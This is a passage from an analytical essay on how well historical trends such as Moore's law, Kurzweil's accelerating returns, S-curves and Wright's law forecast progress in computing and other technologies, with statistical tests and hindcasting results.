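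Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) extends the chart to 2023. It now begins in 1939 with the Z2, built by the German engineer Konrad Zuse, and ends with a Google AI chip. Over those 84 years, the computing that a dollar buys rose about 20 quadrillion-fold, doubling about every year and a half. The later starting date removes the Analytical Engine, but also the period of slowest progress.

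Moravec's chart, in a 1998 article on when computers would match the brain, covers the same century as Kurzweil's original. In 2006, Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT compiled a broader set of series on storing, transmitting and transforming information, which Nagy and colleagues later used. The storage data run from punch cards through magnetic tape and magnetic disks to optical disks, and the transmission data run from single cables through coaxial cables to optical cables. Koh and Magee measured each of the three functions with and without accounting for cost, which gives six series.

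| Series | Span | Measure | Machines | Growth by period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 1900–1998 | Calculations per second per $1,000 | 49 well-known machines | Doubling every 3 years in 1910–1950, every 2 in 1950–1966, every year by 2001 |
| Moravec | 1900–1998 | Million instructions per second per $1,000 | Hand calculation, calculators and computers | About a thousandfold in 1900–1940, a millionfold in 1940–1980, faster since |
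| Nordhaus | 1850–2006 | Cost per unit of computing power | 253 devices, ordinary and outstanding | Almost flat until about 1944, then halving every 1 to 3 years |
| Koh and Magee | Mostly nineteenth century to early 2000s | Storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without cost | Record holders only | One constant rate fitted to each series |

In all four series, performance improved enormously, and fastest after 1940. This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent series would provide, because many of the same famous machines appear in several of them, and Nordhaus took some of his figures for manual calculation from Moravec.

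Moravec and Nordhaus disagree about how fast computing improved before the 1940s. Moravec's thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940 amounts to a doubling every four years. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier draft of his study, put the improvement over the whole century before the Second World War at perhaps a factor of ten. If Moravec is right, electronics sped up exponential growth that was already under way with mechanical calculators, but if Nordhaus is right, there was hardly any earlier trend for electronics to continue.

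In the published study, Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change in 1945 and every ten years after that.

| Period | Fall in cost, logarithmic percent per year | Halving time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6 | More than 100 |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
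| After 1995 | 60.8 | 1.1 |

The rate before 1945 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A separate test placed the break in 1944, though neighbouring years also fit the data. Nordhaus never found the cause of the slowdown in the 1970s. Even within the fast period, the halving time varied more than threefold from decade to decade. A forecaster in 1985 who extended the trend of the previous ten years would have expected costs to fall about ninefold by 1995, but by these estimates they fell about 1,700-fold.

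The starting date makes an even larger difference. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) started from 1940 and found that computing power had grown 55 percent a year. The 2002 draft started from 1900 and gave 30 to 35 percent a year for performance per dollar or per hour of labour. The published figure for cost since 1850 works out at about 21 percent a year. The measures differ somewhat, but most of the gap comes from how many slow years each average includes. Over 30 years, the lowest rate gives a 300-fold improvement and the highest about 500,000-fold.

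### Exponential or faster?

Koh and Magee assumed that each of their series grew at a constant rate. Nagy and colleagues tested this assumption on the same data with a more flexible curve:

log y(t) = (1/λ) × log[1 + λ(α + βt)] + error

Here α and β set the level and pace, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. A positive λ gives slower-than-exponential growth, and a negative λ gives the hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero. The researchers also allowed for errors that persist. A technology ahead of its trend this year will probably be ahead next year too, so a method that treats the two observations as independent will overstate the evidence.

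In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant. The researchers also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a "piecewise" exponential, which is two exponentials joined at a date estimated from the data. They compared the curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The piecewise curve did better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, and the double exponential did worse in four, but the differences were too small to show which curve was best.

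The piecewise curve describes a trend that sped up once and has been exponential since. Given its success, rejecting one constant rate for the whole record does not show that growth is still accelerating. Nagy and colleagues nevertheless expected the piecewise curve to predict badly, because an analyst who allows two trends has no reason to exclude a third. They also repeated the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell almost any story by choosing where the segments begin and end.

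The six rejections are also weaker evidence than six independent ones would be, because the series cover only three functions. The measures with and without cost for each function come from the same history, and cheaper electronics contributed to progress in several of the series.

How much the choice of curve matters depends on the horizon. Suppose performance now doubles every 1.5 years. If that rate continues, performance will grow about a millionfold in 30 years. If the growth rate itself rises as fast as in Kurzweil's formula, performance will grow about 19 millionfold. If performance follows a hyperbola whose doubling time shrinks by 0.02 years (about a week) every year, it will grow about 49 millionfold.

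Past data would barely distinguish the last two curves, which differ by about 6 percent when traced back 30 years from today. They differ by a factor of nearly three million when extended 60 years into the future, and the hyperbola reaches infinity after 75 years. A forecaster who fitted a plain exponential to the last 30 years of either curve would underestimate future growth. The average doubling time for that period is about 1.8 years, so the forecaster would predict a gain of only about 110,000-fold over the next 30 years.

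The record since then gives little support to further acceleration in ordinary processors. Coyle and Hampton found that SPEC scores had risen about a hundredfold since 2000, doubling roughly every three years. In every period they studied, performance per processor took more than two years to double. Their prices are for processors and Nordhaus's are for whole computers, so the two series can't simply be joined, but a forecaster who had extended the hyperbola for ordinary processors would have overestimated their progress.

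### Tuomi's objections

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, the innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi questioned whether chips had ever followed the trend people claimed. KurzweilAI announced in *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate the matter at a conference that year.

Tuomi's first complaint is that the definition of Moore's law kept changing. Moore's 1965 version described the chips with the cheapest components, while his 1975 version described the most complex chips that existed. In the 1980s people described the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months, and in the 1990s as a doubling of processor power, or of computing power at a fixed cost, over the same interval. Tuomi argued that supporters could choose whichever version fitted.

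This is a fair criticism of how people use Moore's law, but it applies much less to Kurzweil's historical chart. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as only the fifth stage of a longer trend, and the chart measures calculations per second for a fixed amount of money throughout. The criticism applies more to his projections, where he switched to neural network calculations. His updated chart has a similar problem because it ends with a specialised AI chip that reaches its highest speeds on low-precision numbers. Fast 8-bit multiplication is useful for running a neural network, but a scientist who needs high precision cannot treat the chip as a faster version of an earlier machine.

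Tuomi also accused Moore of choosing convenient data. In 1975, Moore reported that since 1959 the largest chips had grown about 20-fold in area and components had become about 32 times denser. Together these changes account for a 640-fold increase in components per chip. Moore credited a further factor of 100 to clever design, which brought the total to 64,000 components, close to his forecast of 65,000. But as Tuomi pointed out, the chip behind this total stored 16,384 bits, Moore's own chart showed it with about 32,000 components, and Intel sold it for only a few months. Intel did not introduce a 64-kilobit memory until 1979.

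That weakens the story of a perfect forecast but matters much less for the trend. Growth from one component in 1959 to 64,000 in 1975 is a doubling every 12 months, and growth to 16,000 is a doubling every 14 months. Kurzweil's general defence, that his evidence comes from many machines rather than one, works well against this sort of objection. A single wrong point can barely change a line that rises through many powers of ten, unless the point is near one end, as the Analytical Engine is.

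Tuomi's claim that Moore's law "never was valid" is harder to assess. He meant that chips had not followed the specific rates people claimed for them, but Kurzweil does not need any of those rates to hold, because he expects the doubling time to shrink. A forecast that allows the rate to change is testable only if it specifies how the rate will change. Kurzweil's 2001 formula does, and it implies that performance for a fixed sum would grow about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book puts the actual gain since 2005 at about 11,200-fold, roughly one-twentieth of what the formula implied. That is a doubling every 16 months, which is very fast but slower than the one-year doubling he reported in 2001.

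Tuomi's last objection is that the semiconductor industry had grown under unusual economic conditions that were now changing. The microprocessor, for example, let chipmakers sell one design for thousands of purposes and leave much of the cost of designing complete systems to their customers. Progress depended mainly on what the industry could supply, as if demand were unlimited. If he was right, the trend reflects the circumstances of one industry rather than a general law.

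Kurzweil's answer is that the trend began before the chip industry did. Whether it began before 1940 depends on whether Moravec's or Nordhaus's figures are right. The evidence is stronger for 1945 to 1965, when computers used vacuum tubes and individual transistors. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of computation fell in those years at a rate that would also have been fast for the chip industry. The special conditions that Tuomi described may have helped to keep costs falling later, but they cannot explain how the rapid decline began.

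### Which machines and which measure

Nagy and colleagues defend using only record machines on the grounds that many historical data are missing and that an analyst interested in the frontier does not have to track every ordinary machine. But a series of records can never fall, and it rises when historians find more machines, even if nothing has improved. If performance follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the best of 50 machines will typically be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the best of five. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.7, the best machine in the larger sample will look about three times better. Because far more data survive for recent machines, this effect could make growth look faster than it was. It is much too small to produce a trillionfold gain, but it could help make a straight trend line curve slightly upward.

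The fastest computer is also not always the best value for money. Nordhaus reports that the fastest supercomputer's speed grew 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006, a higher rate than for the small computers in his sample. But a stock IBM supercomputer in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of raw performance as a Dell personal computer. Supercomputer makers had probably also tuned their machines to the benchmark, which makes its scores a poor guide to how useful the machines were in practice.

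Two reasonable benchmarks can give different rates of improvement for the same machines. Nordhaus compared two tests of personal computers on 30 machines from 1998 and 1999. The scores were very closely correlated, yet performance per dollar improved 38 percent a year on one test and 24 percent on the other. Over the longer period from 1992 to 2002, the second test gave 52 percent a year and his own index gave 62 percent. The gap between 38 and 24 percent a year would compound to a factor of more than 20 if it persisted for 30 years.

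Choosing a measure after the fact is a subtler problem. Up to 2006, clock speed was very closely correlated with Nordhaus's measure of computing power, and an analyst in 1995 might well have preferred it because it is easy to look up. Clock speed then stalled. As Coyle and Hampton explain, engineers had been able to put more transistors on a chip without using more power, and when that stopped being possible, around 2004, heat limited how fast a chip could run. Manufacturers turned to chips with several processing cores. After 2005, benchmark scores for finishing one task improved more slowly, while scores for finishing many tasks at once kept rising at about the old rate until around 2015.

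Today an analyst can drop clock speed and say that throughput was always the function that mattered. This makes sense for someone who runs a data centre, but not for a user whose program cannot be divided among cores. It also makes the trend look more reliable than it would have seemed to a forecaster who had to choose between the two measures in 1995.

Changes in quality mostly make Nordhaus's index understate the fall in cost. A modern computer can do things that no amount of money would have bought in 1900, so he argues that the cost of today's mix of tasks has fallen even faster than the index. Buyers now also pay for much besides calculation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the money bought disks, ports, software and assembly. If such extras make up three-quarters of the cost of a modern machine and none of the cost of an old one, as Nordhaus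 assumes, leaving them out would raise the estimated fall in cost over four decades from 45 to 48 percent a year. However, he counted neither the cost nor the benefit of separate software and networks, which people need to get much use out of the hardware.

### How many handovers are there?

For a forecaster who does not know the next technology, the number of times one technology replaced another matters more than the number of machines. That number is small and depends on how the history is divided. Nordhaus's seven stages include six replacements, and Kurzweil's five technologies include four. Koh and Magee's series for calculation has only three, because it goes directly from mechanical calculators to vacuum tubes. Laplace's rule puts the chance of another success at 80 percent after three successes, 83 percent after four, and 88 percent after six.

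Of these handovers, only those from vacuum tubes to transistors and from separate transistors to chips tested whether rapid growth could continue through a change of technology. Rapid growth continued both times, but after two successes Laplace's rule gives only a three-in-four chance that it will continue through the next change. Earlier, when electromechanical machines replaced mechanical ones, there was hardly any growth to interrupt, if Nordhaus is right about the years before 1945. The arrival of electronic machines did not continue a trend either, since it coincided with the largest break in the whole record.

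In Koh and Magee's data, performance also kept improving through five changes of technology in storage and transmission: three in storage, from punch cards to optical disks, and two in transmission, from single to optical cables. These strengthen the case that trends persist across such changes, but they are not five independent pieces of evidence, because progress in all three functions drew on some of the same science and funding, and because Koh and Magee studied functions already known to have improved rapidly.

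The series establish that computing kept getting better and cheaper through several changes of technology, at rates that no single technology could have sustained for a century. A forecaster can therefore reasonably expect another technology to succeed silicon. But there are too few relevant cases to show that the successor will be ready when silicon stops improving, or that costs will then fall at the same rate.

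## How single technologies improve and replace one another

Other technologies provide more examples of replacement than computing does. Their histories also show what happens within each stage, which matters because a forecaster has to decide whether a pause in one technology's improvement is temporary or final.

### The envelope-curve argument

Forecasters associate the envelope-curve argument with Robert Ayres, a physicist and economist who published a book on technological forecasting in 1969. The argument, like Kurzweil's about succession, is that the best available performance keeps rising because new technologies take over from those that level off. A forecaster should therefore extend the curve of best available performance, called the envelope, rather than the curve of the technology currently in use.

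Ayres (1987), in *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle*, explains why single technologies level off. A breakthrough opens up new possibilities, and research at first brings large improvements. The gains then shrink as researchers use up the best ideas, until progress meets a barrier. One of his examples, taken from the management consultant Richard Foster, is the cord that reinforces tyres. The first $60 million of research on rayon cord raised its performance by 800 percent, the next $15 million added 25 percent, and the last $25 million added 5 percent. By then nylon was better than rayon, and polyester was improving rapidly while nylon neared its own limits.

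MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* draws the envelope by joining the tangents of successive S-curves and extending the resulting line. Between the points where it touches the curves, that line runs above actual performance, so it doesn't show the slow periods around each change of technology. Nagy and colleagues plotted the best performance at each date, which keeps those periods visible and is the better method for estimating performance in a particular year.

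Either way, a steady rise depends, as Kurzweil's argument does, on successors that bring similar gains at similar intervals. When the gains are small, an envelope can level off just as a single technology can, as happened in oil refining. According to figures that Ayres takes from the economist John Enos, the first process for "cracking" heavy oil into gasoline, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. Three later processes, which refiners introduced between 1922 and 1942, cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million. Each raised the fuel's performance by only 22 to 35 percent, and together they roughly doubled it. Performance had not risen again when Ayres wrote in 1987, so anyone who projected the envelope's rise forward in 1942 would have been wrong for the next 45 years.

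Ayres thought breakthroughs were "not random events". Experts often see an opportunity coming, which is why Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. But he thought the exact timing was very difficult to predict, and his account of the transistor suggests why. Around 1940, managers at Bell Telephone Laboratories worried that the relays in telephone exchanges would use huge amounts of electricity by the 1960s. They looked for a switch that needed less power, and by 1948 a small team had made and tested transistors. Few people understood at first that transistors would also solve the unreliability of vacuum tubes.

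This history counts against Kurzweil's claim that a stalling technology creates the pressure that produces its successor. The search that led to the replacement of vacuum tubes in computers began in the telephone industry, before electronic computers were in use. This is partly good news for forecasters of computing, because a successor can come from outside the field. But its arrival date can then depend on needs unrelated to computing.

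Ayres later became more cautious. In *Turning point* (2006), he gave inertia as the strongest reason to expect economic growth to continue, and cited his own earlier defence of envelope curves. But he argued that nobody could take exponential growth until 2100 for granted, partly because the greatest gains in the efficiency of American power stations and engines had come before 1970. He was writing about the whole economy, but inertia is an equally limited argument for computing. It makes the next few years likely to resemble the last few, and gives little information about whether the next technology will have a successor.

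### What irregular arrivals do to a forecast

If each new technology multiplies performance by 100 and one arrives every 10 years, performance doubles every 10/6.64, or about 1.5, years on average, since 100 is 2 to the power 6.64. Over 30 years, three successors multiply performance by a million.

Now let the successors arrive at random, still once every 10 years on average, with the same chance of an arrival in any month however long ago the last one came. The number of arrivals then follows a Poisson distribution:

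P(k arrivals in T years) = e^(−T/10) × (T/10)^k / k!

The chance of no arrival in 20 years is e^(−2), or 13.5 percent. The expected number of arrivals in 30 years is still 3, with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7.

| Successors in 30 years | Probability | Growth in performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | None |
| 1 | 14.9% | 100-fold |
| 2 | 22.4% | 10,000-fold |
| 3 | 22.4% | Millionfold |
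| 4 | 16.8% | 100-millionfold |
| 5 | 10.1% | 10-billionfold |
| 6 or more | 8.4% | Trillionfold or more |

The forecast of a millionfold gain is still the median, but it is at least 100 times too high in 42 percent of cases. About nine in ten cases fall between a 100-fold gain and a trillionfold one. The average, about 10^129, is useless here because a few extremely unlikely futures with hundreds of successors dominate it.

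Uncertainty about the multiplier for each successor matters much less than uncertainty about the number of successors. If the multiplier typically varies between about 30 and 300, the standard deviation of total growth rises only from 3.5 to 3.6 powers of ten.

Even if past successors arrived at regular intervals, the forecast remains uncertain because the forecaster has to estimate the average interval from only a few arrivals. Three successors in the past 30 years give an estimated interval of 10 years. But if the true average were 20 years, there would be a 19 percent chance of seeing three or more in that time. The expected number for the next 30 years would then be 1.5, which corresponds to a 1,000-fold gain instead of a millionfold one.

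These calculations may be too pessimistic, because they assume that a successor is no more likely to arrive after a long wait than after a short one. A new technology usually has to pass through several stages of development, which makes very short and very long intervals rarer. If a successor needs four stages averaging 2.5 years each, the chance of waiting more than 20 years after the last arrival falls from 13.5 to about 4 percent. The standard deviation of the number of successors arriving in 30 years falls from 1.7 to about 0.9, but one standard deviation is still a factor of more than 60.

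A new technology often starts out worse than the established one and affects the envelope only once it becomes better, which gives forecasters some warning. A forecaster looking five years ahead can check whether a plausible successor already works in a laboratory, and should widen the forecast range if none does. For a forecast 30 years ahead, this check covers at most the first one or two successors.

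### Steps and waits in real technologies

Real technologies seem to improve irregularly. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis studied 14 technologies from four markets and found that performance rose in steps, with periods of little improvement between them, instead of following a single S-curve. If that is typical, a flat stretch is weak evidence that a technology has reached its ceiling, and a company that abandons a technology during one may miss the next improvement.

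Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays level for a while and then jumps. The length of the wait and the size of the jump depend on factors such as when the technology entered the market and how many others it competes with. They tested the model on a combined 804 years of data from 25 technologies in six markets. The model predicted better than the traditional smooth curves, including the exponential that represents Moore's law. No version of Moore's law held for every technology, even within a single market.

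The model can also forecast a technology that has no track record by using the histories of other technologies. The forecaster still has to know when the new technology entered the market and how many competitors it had, so this method helps with a new product but not with one that nobody has conceived.

Surprisingly, as the number of competing technologies rose, each one improved in smaller steps and after longer waits. One explanation Sood and colleagues consider is that the technologies split a limited supply of money and researchers. If so, having a dozen candidates to succeed silicon is less reassuring than it seems, because each may develop more slowly than it would alone.

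*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, October 2026), the largest study of this kind, combined the catalogues of two distributors of electronic components, DigiKey and Mouser, into 1.74 million product records. It defined a capability as one numerical property of one kind of component, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each capability, it found the level that only the best 1 percent of each year's new products reached. The frontier is the highest such level so far, and an advance is a rise in the frontier of more than about 26 percent.

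M'Hamdi and Jeong looked most closely at 29 hand-picked capabilities. They counted 63 episodes, or runs of consecutive years in which the frontier advanced, and 49 of these (77.8 percent) lasted a single observed year. They also examined 73 three-year windows and found that, on average, 79.3 percent of the total gain, measured in logarithms, came in the first year.

The method produces some of the suddenness in both figures, so they are weaker evidence for sudden jumps than they appear. The frontier tracks the best performance to date, so it can only stay level or rise. A capability that improved by a steady 20 percent a year would double in under four years without any year counting as an advance. Where data are missing, several years of progress can appear as one step.

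Another problem is that every window begins with an advance, so the first year always contains a large gain, while the next two may contain none. Among the 204 capabilities in the wider part of the study, about one year in nine brought an advance. If equal advances came independently at that rate, with no progress in between, the first year would supply about 89 percent of the gain in such windows, and 89 percent of episodes would last one year. The 29 hand-picked capabilities may have advanced more often, which would lower both numbers. Even so, chance could easily produce a concentration as high as the one observed, and M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that establishing a mechanism would require comparing the data with models of smooth progress and of rare events.

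They also tested whether an advance becomes more likely as the time since the last one lengthens, as it should if pressure builds up during a stall. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction, and it was indistinguishable from chance once they allowed for slow changes in the overall rate. With only 109 complete intervals between advances, the test could have missed a modest effect. Most of these advances were presumably improvements within a technology rather than replacements of it. Still, the result gives no support for predicting a breakthrough because one seems overdue.

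### Can other data predict the next step?

Even if steps are irregular, market conditions might help predict them. M'Hamdi and Jeong tested this on the 204 capabilities with two statistical models that estimate the chance of an advance in a given year. The smaller model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent change and the time since its last advance. The larger model added 20 indicators of market conditions, including the number of products, competition among manufacturers and changes in the typical product. The researchers tested both models on each year from 2005 to 2023, fitting them only to data from earlier years.

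The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a case with an advance above a case without one, where guessing gives 0.5. Adding the indicators lowered this score in 15 of the 19 years, and by 0.042 on average. The larger model was also overconfident. Its forecasts between 20 and 30 percent averaged 24 percent, but advances followed only 10.7 percent of the time.

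Too little data is probably part of the reason. The test years contained only 262 advances, and in the earliest years the researchers had as few as 55 cases for estimating the effects of all 24 variables. The catalogues also omit prices, sales and research budgets, any of which might predict an advance. Given these limits, the study shows that more detail can make a forecast worse, even when it all concerns the right industry, but not that advances are unpredictable in principle.

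### How jumpy parts can make a smooth total

Smooth growth in computing as a whole is compatible with jumpy components. Let total performance grow by g powers of ten a year on average, through independent random advances of s powers of ten each. After T years,

standard deviation of growth = √(g × s × T)

again in powers of ten. For the same average growth, many small advances therefore leave less uncertainty than a few large ones.

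A hypothetical computer has ten important components. Each component advances once every 15 years on average, and each advance doubles the performance of the whole machine. Any one component has a 37 percent chance of making no advance in 15 years, so its history would show sudden steps separated by waits. But the machine gets an advance every 1.5 years on average, the same doubling time as in the earlier example. After 30 years it has had 20 doublings on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5. The range within one standard deviation is about 47,000-fold to 23 million-fold. For successors that each multiply performance by 100, the corresponding range is about 350-fold to 3 billion-fold.

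This smoothing depends on the components contributing separately. But often the weakest part limits the whole, and Ayres gives many historical examples. Richard Trevithick's early steam locomotive failed because it was too heavy for the existing wooden and cast-iron rails, and practical railways were not possible until rolled iron rails arrived in 1821. Steady progress in one part can also produce a sudden change in what people can make. Raising the temperature of a furnace from 1,300°C to 1,350°C brought little benefit in the nineteenth century, but raising it from 1,500°C to 1,550°C made large-scale steelmaking possible, because the process needs about 1,540°C.

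Smoothing is also likely to be weakest when the underlying technology stops improving, which is when a forecaster needs it most. While silicon keeps improving, advances in memory, processor design and manufacturing come at different times, so their effects partly average out. If the transistor itself stops improving, all of these suffer together. A long smooth record within one implementation is therefore poor evidence about the switch to another. The calculation with a few large steps is the better guide to that switch.

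### Estimating a ceiling from early data

Most research on S-curves concerns adoption, the spread of a technology among its users, rather than performance. Ayres's report uses the same logistic equation for both, but market size limits adoption, while physics and engineering limit performance. Transistors, for example, replaced vacuum tubes in nearly all computers within a few years, and their performance kept improving for decades afterward.

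The frontier can also move without most products following it, so a forecast of the best available performance is a poor guide to what most buyers will own. For the typical capability among M'Hamdi and Jeong's 29, only 1.46 percent of products came within 25 percent of the frontier. In their wider set, the gap between leading and typical products widened for 179 of 204 capabilities.

An S-curve's ceiling is hard to see in early data, which affects forecasts of both adoption and performance. For example, two logistic curves might both start at 1 with an initial growth rate of 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms, but have ceilings of 100 and 1,000. After five years they would stand at 5.5 and 5.7, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. They would reach 25 and 32 after ten years, and 92 and 523 after 20.

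Standard methods of fitting an S-curve also tend to underestimate its ceiling. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, shows that this bias can persist even when 30 percent of the curve is visible, and that the estimates vary widely. When an S-curve fitted to a young technology predicts that growth will soon level off, the prediction may therefore result from this bias.

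One remedy is to use data from technologies that have already matured. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) compiled the adoption histories of 120 such technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the curves had very similar shapes. They used this similarity in a Bayesian method that starts from the typical pattern of past technologies and adjusts as data on the new one come in. When they tested the method on the historical series, its central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when they were made decades ahead and the technology had reached only 5 percent of its eventual adoption.

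That accuracy is impressive, but it applies only to technologies that complete an S-curve. Wagenvoort's data cleaning kept only series that covered the whole curve, so technologies that were abandoned early could not count as failures. A forecaster also cannot know when adoption has reached 5 percent of its final level, because that level is not yet known.

The method's ranges for current technologies are much wider than a factor of two. For solar power in 2050, the August 2026 paper by Wagenvoort and colleagues gives a 90 percent range of 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year (a petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours), so the top is 16 times the bottom. Wagenvoort's thesis, from earlier that year, gives a range of 13 to 470, a factor of 36. Changes between these two similar pieces of work more than halved the ratio between the ends of the range but hardly moved the median, which went from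 roughly 80 to 85. The width of such a range is therefore itself uncertain, and its ends are not firm limits.

A curve that fits the data well can still mislead readers who forget what it measures. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns that cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares are not interchangeable. When the number of machines in use follows a symmetrical S-curve, annual additions peak as the stock reaches half its ceiling, then fall while the stock doubles. Just after that peak, an analyst tracking additions could truthfully report a decline while one tracking the stock reports that half the growth is still to come.

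Tankwa adds that people are especially likely to be overconfident in curves fitted to early-stage technologies, and recommends treating S-curves as regularities in data, not as causes or laws. Inferring performance from adoption requires the same caution. If sales of personal computers level off because nearly everyone who wants one has one, that does not show how much cheaper calculation can become.

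## Tests that forecast the past from older data

A curve can pass through every past observation and still forecast badly. Suppose a product's price over six years was $100, $62, $35, $24, $13 and $8. A fifth-degree polynomial, which has six adjustable numbers, fits all six prices exactly and predicts $80 for the seventh year. A steady exponential decline from the first price to the last misses the four prices in between and predicts about $4.80, which is far more believable.

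Hindcasting exposes overfitting. A researcher picks a past date, hides all the later data, fits the method to what remains and compares its forecasts with what happened. The polynomial fitted to six years of data does badly because it is flexible enough to match chance variations in those years, which do not repeat.

*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the later counts fell within the predicted range, but the test shows little because it covers only one technology, one starting date and a short horizon. A systematic hindcast forecasts from every possible starting date for many technologies.

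Even then, some hindsight remains. Anyone who tests Moore's law today chose it knowing that it had become famous for working.

### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, mainly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with each series covering 10 to 39 years. They tested six proposed laws, which differ in what they use to predict cost.

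| Law | Predicts cost from | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, generalized | The date | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Goddard | Annual production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual and cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
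| Nordhaus | The date and cumulative production | Good fits, erratic forecasts |

Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aircraft by Theodore Wright. It says that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

With w = 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. Under Goddard's law, the fall comes from economies of scale instead, so only the current rate of production matters.

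The last law in the table, from Nordhaus, who also compiled the two-century record of computing, combined Moore's and Wright's laws. Rather like the polynomial, it fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. Production usually rises over time, so a short series gives little basis for separating the effects of production and time, and an error in separating them distorts the forecast from the start. M'Hamdi and Jeong had a similar problem with a different kind of data when adding market indicators made their forecasts of component advances worse.

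The other five laws produced 37,745 forecast errors, or 7,549 each. The researchers measured an error as the logarithm, to base 10, of the ratio between actual and predicted cost, and ignored its sign. The square root of this error grew roughly in a straight line with the number of years ahead, h:

√error = a + b × h

For all five laws, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b was between 0.024 and 0.028. With typical values of a = 0.175 and b = 0.025, a forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after 10 years and 2.9 after 20.

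Nagy and colleagues found that Moore's and Wright's laws forecast almost equally well. Wright's errors grew slightly more slowly, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The choice of technology mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law. A 20-year forecast would typically be off by a factor of 1.3 for the technology whose errors grew most slowly, and by a factor of nine for the one whose errors grew fastest. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. The average error is therefore a poor guide for computing, whose costs change much faster than the cost of beer.

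### A fitted line or a random walk

Nagy and colleagues forecast costs by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and extending it. This method treats every departure from the line as temporary. Their solar data ended in 2009, when prices had recently risen above the trend, so their forecast began with a sharp one-year drop back to the line.

Farmer and Lafond instead modelled costs as a random walk with drift, in which each year's change is a steady average plus a random shock:

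y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n is the shock. The volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. Each year's change starts from where the last one ended, so a shock shifts all later values of y.

Suppose a component's cost usually falls by 39 percent a year, and this year it costs 15 cents instead of the 10 cents on its trend line. The fitted line predicts 6.1 cents for next year, and the random walk predicts 9.1. The random walk forecast stays 50 percent above the line at every later date because, in that model, the cost has no tendency to return to the line. It also becomes less certain with each year ahead as new shocks accumulate. The scatter around a fitted line stays the same width, so a distant forecast is less certain than a near one only because the slope is uncertain.

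The random walk model made more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead. These hindcasts count against Kurzweil's gas analogy because they suggest that industries do not reliably make up for years of slow progress.

One weakness of the method is that its estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last costs in the window. The method estimates the drift as the average yearly change, which equals the total change divided by the number of years. An unusual cost at either end therefore skews the forecast.

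### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. For most tests, they fitted the model to only five yearly changes, or six years of data, then forecast every later year in the record. The short window wastes information but leaves more years for testing. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

If the shocks are independent, the variance of a forecast h years ahead, based on m past changes, is K² × A, where

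A = h + h²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift. Each shock adds K² to the variance, so h of them add h × K². The second term comes from having to estimate the drift. The estimate is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. An error in the yearly drift repeats every year, so after h years the error is h times as large and its variance is h² × K²/m.

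Future shocks add more to the variance than uncertainty about the drift when h is less than m, and the two add equally when h = m. For a 20-year forecast, A is 20 + 10.8 with 37 past changes and 20 + 80 with five, so with five changes, uncertainty about the drift supplies four-fifths of the variance. The forecaster must also estimate K from the same few changes, which widens the range further. Farmer and Lafond account for this with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails than a bell curve when data are scarce.

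According to the formula, dividing each error by the technology's volatility and by √A should give all the errors the same distribution, so researchers can pool technologies as different as milk and memory chips. Observed errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as independent shocks would produce.

Farmer and Lafond therefore allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year. The shock becomes v(t) + θ × v(t − 1), where v is fresh noise and θ is the share that carries over. A then gives way to

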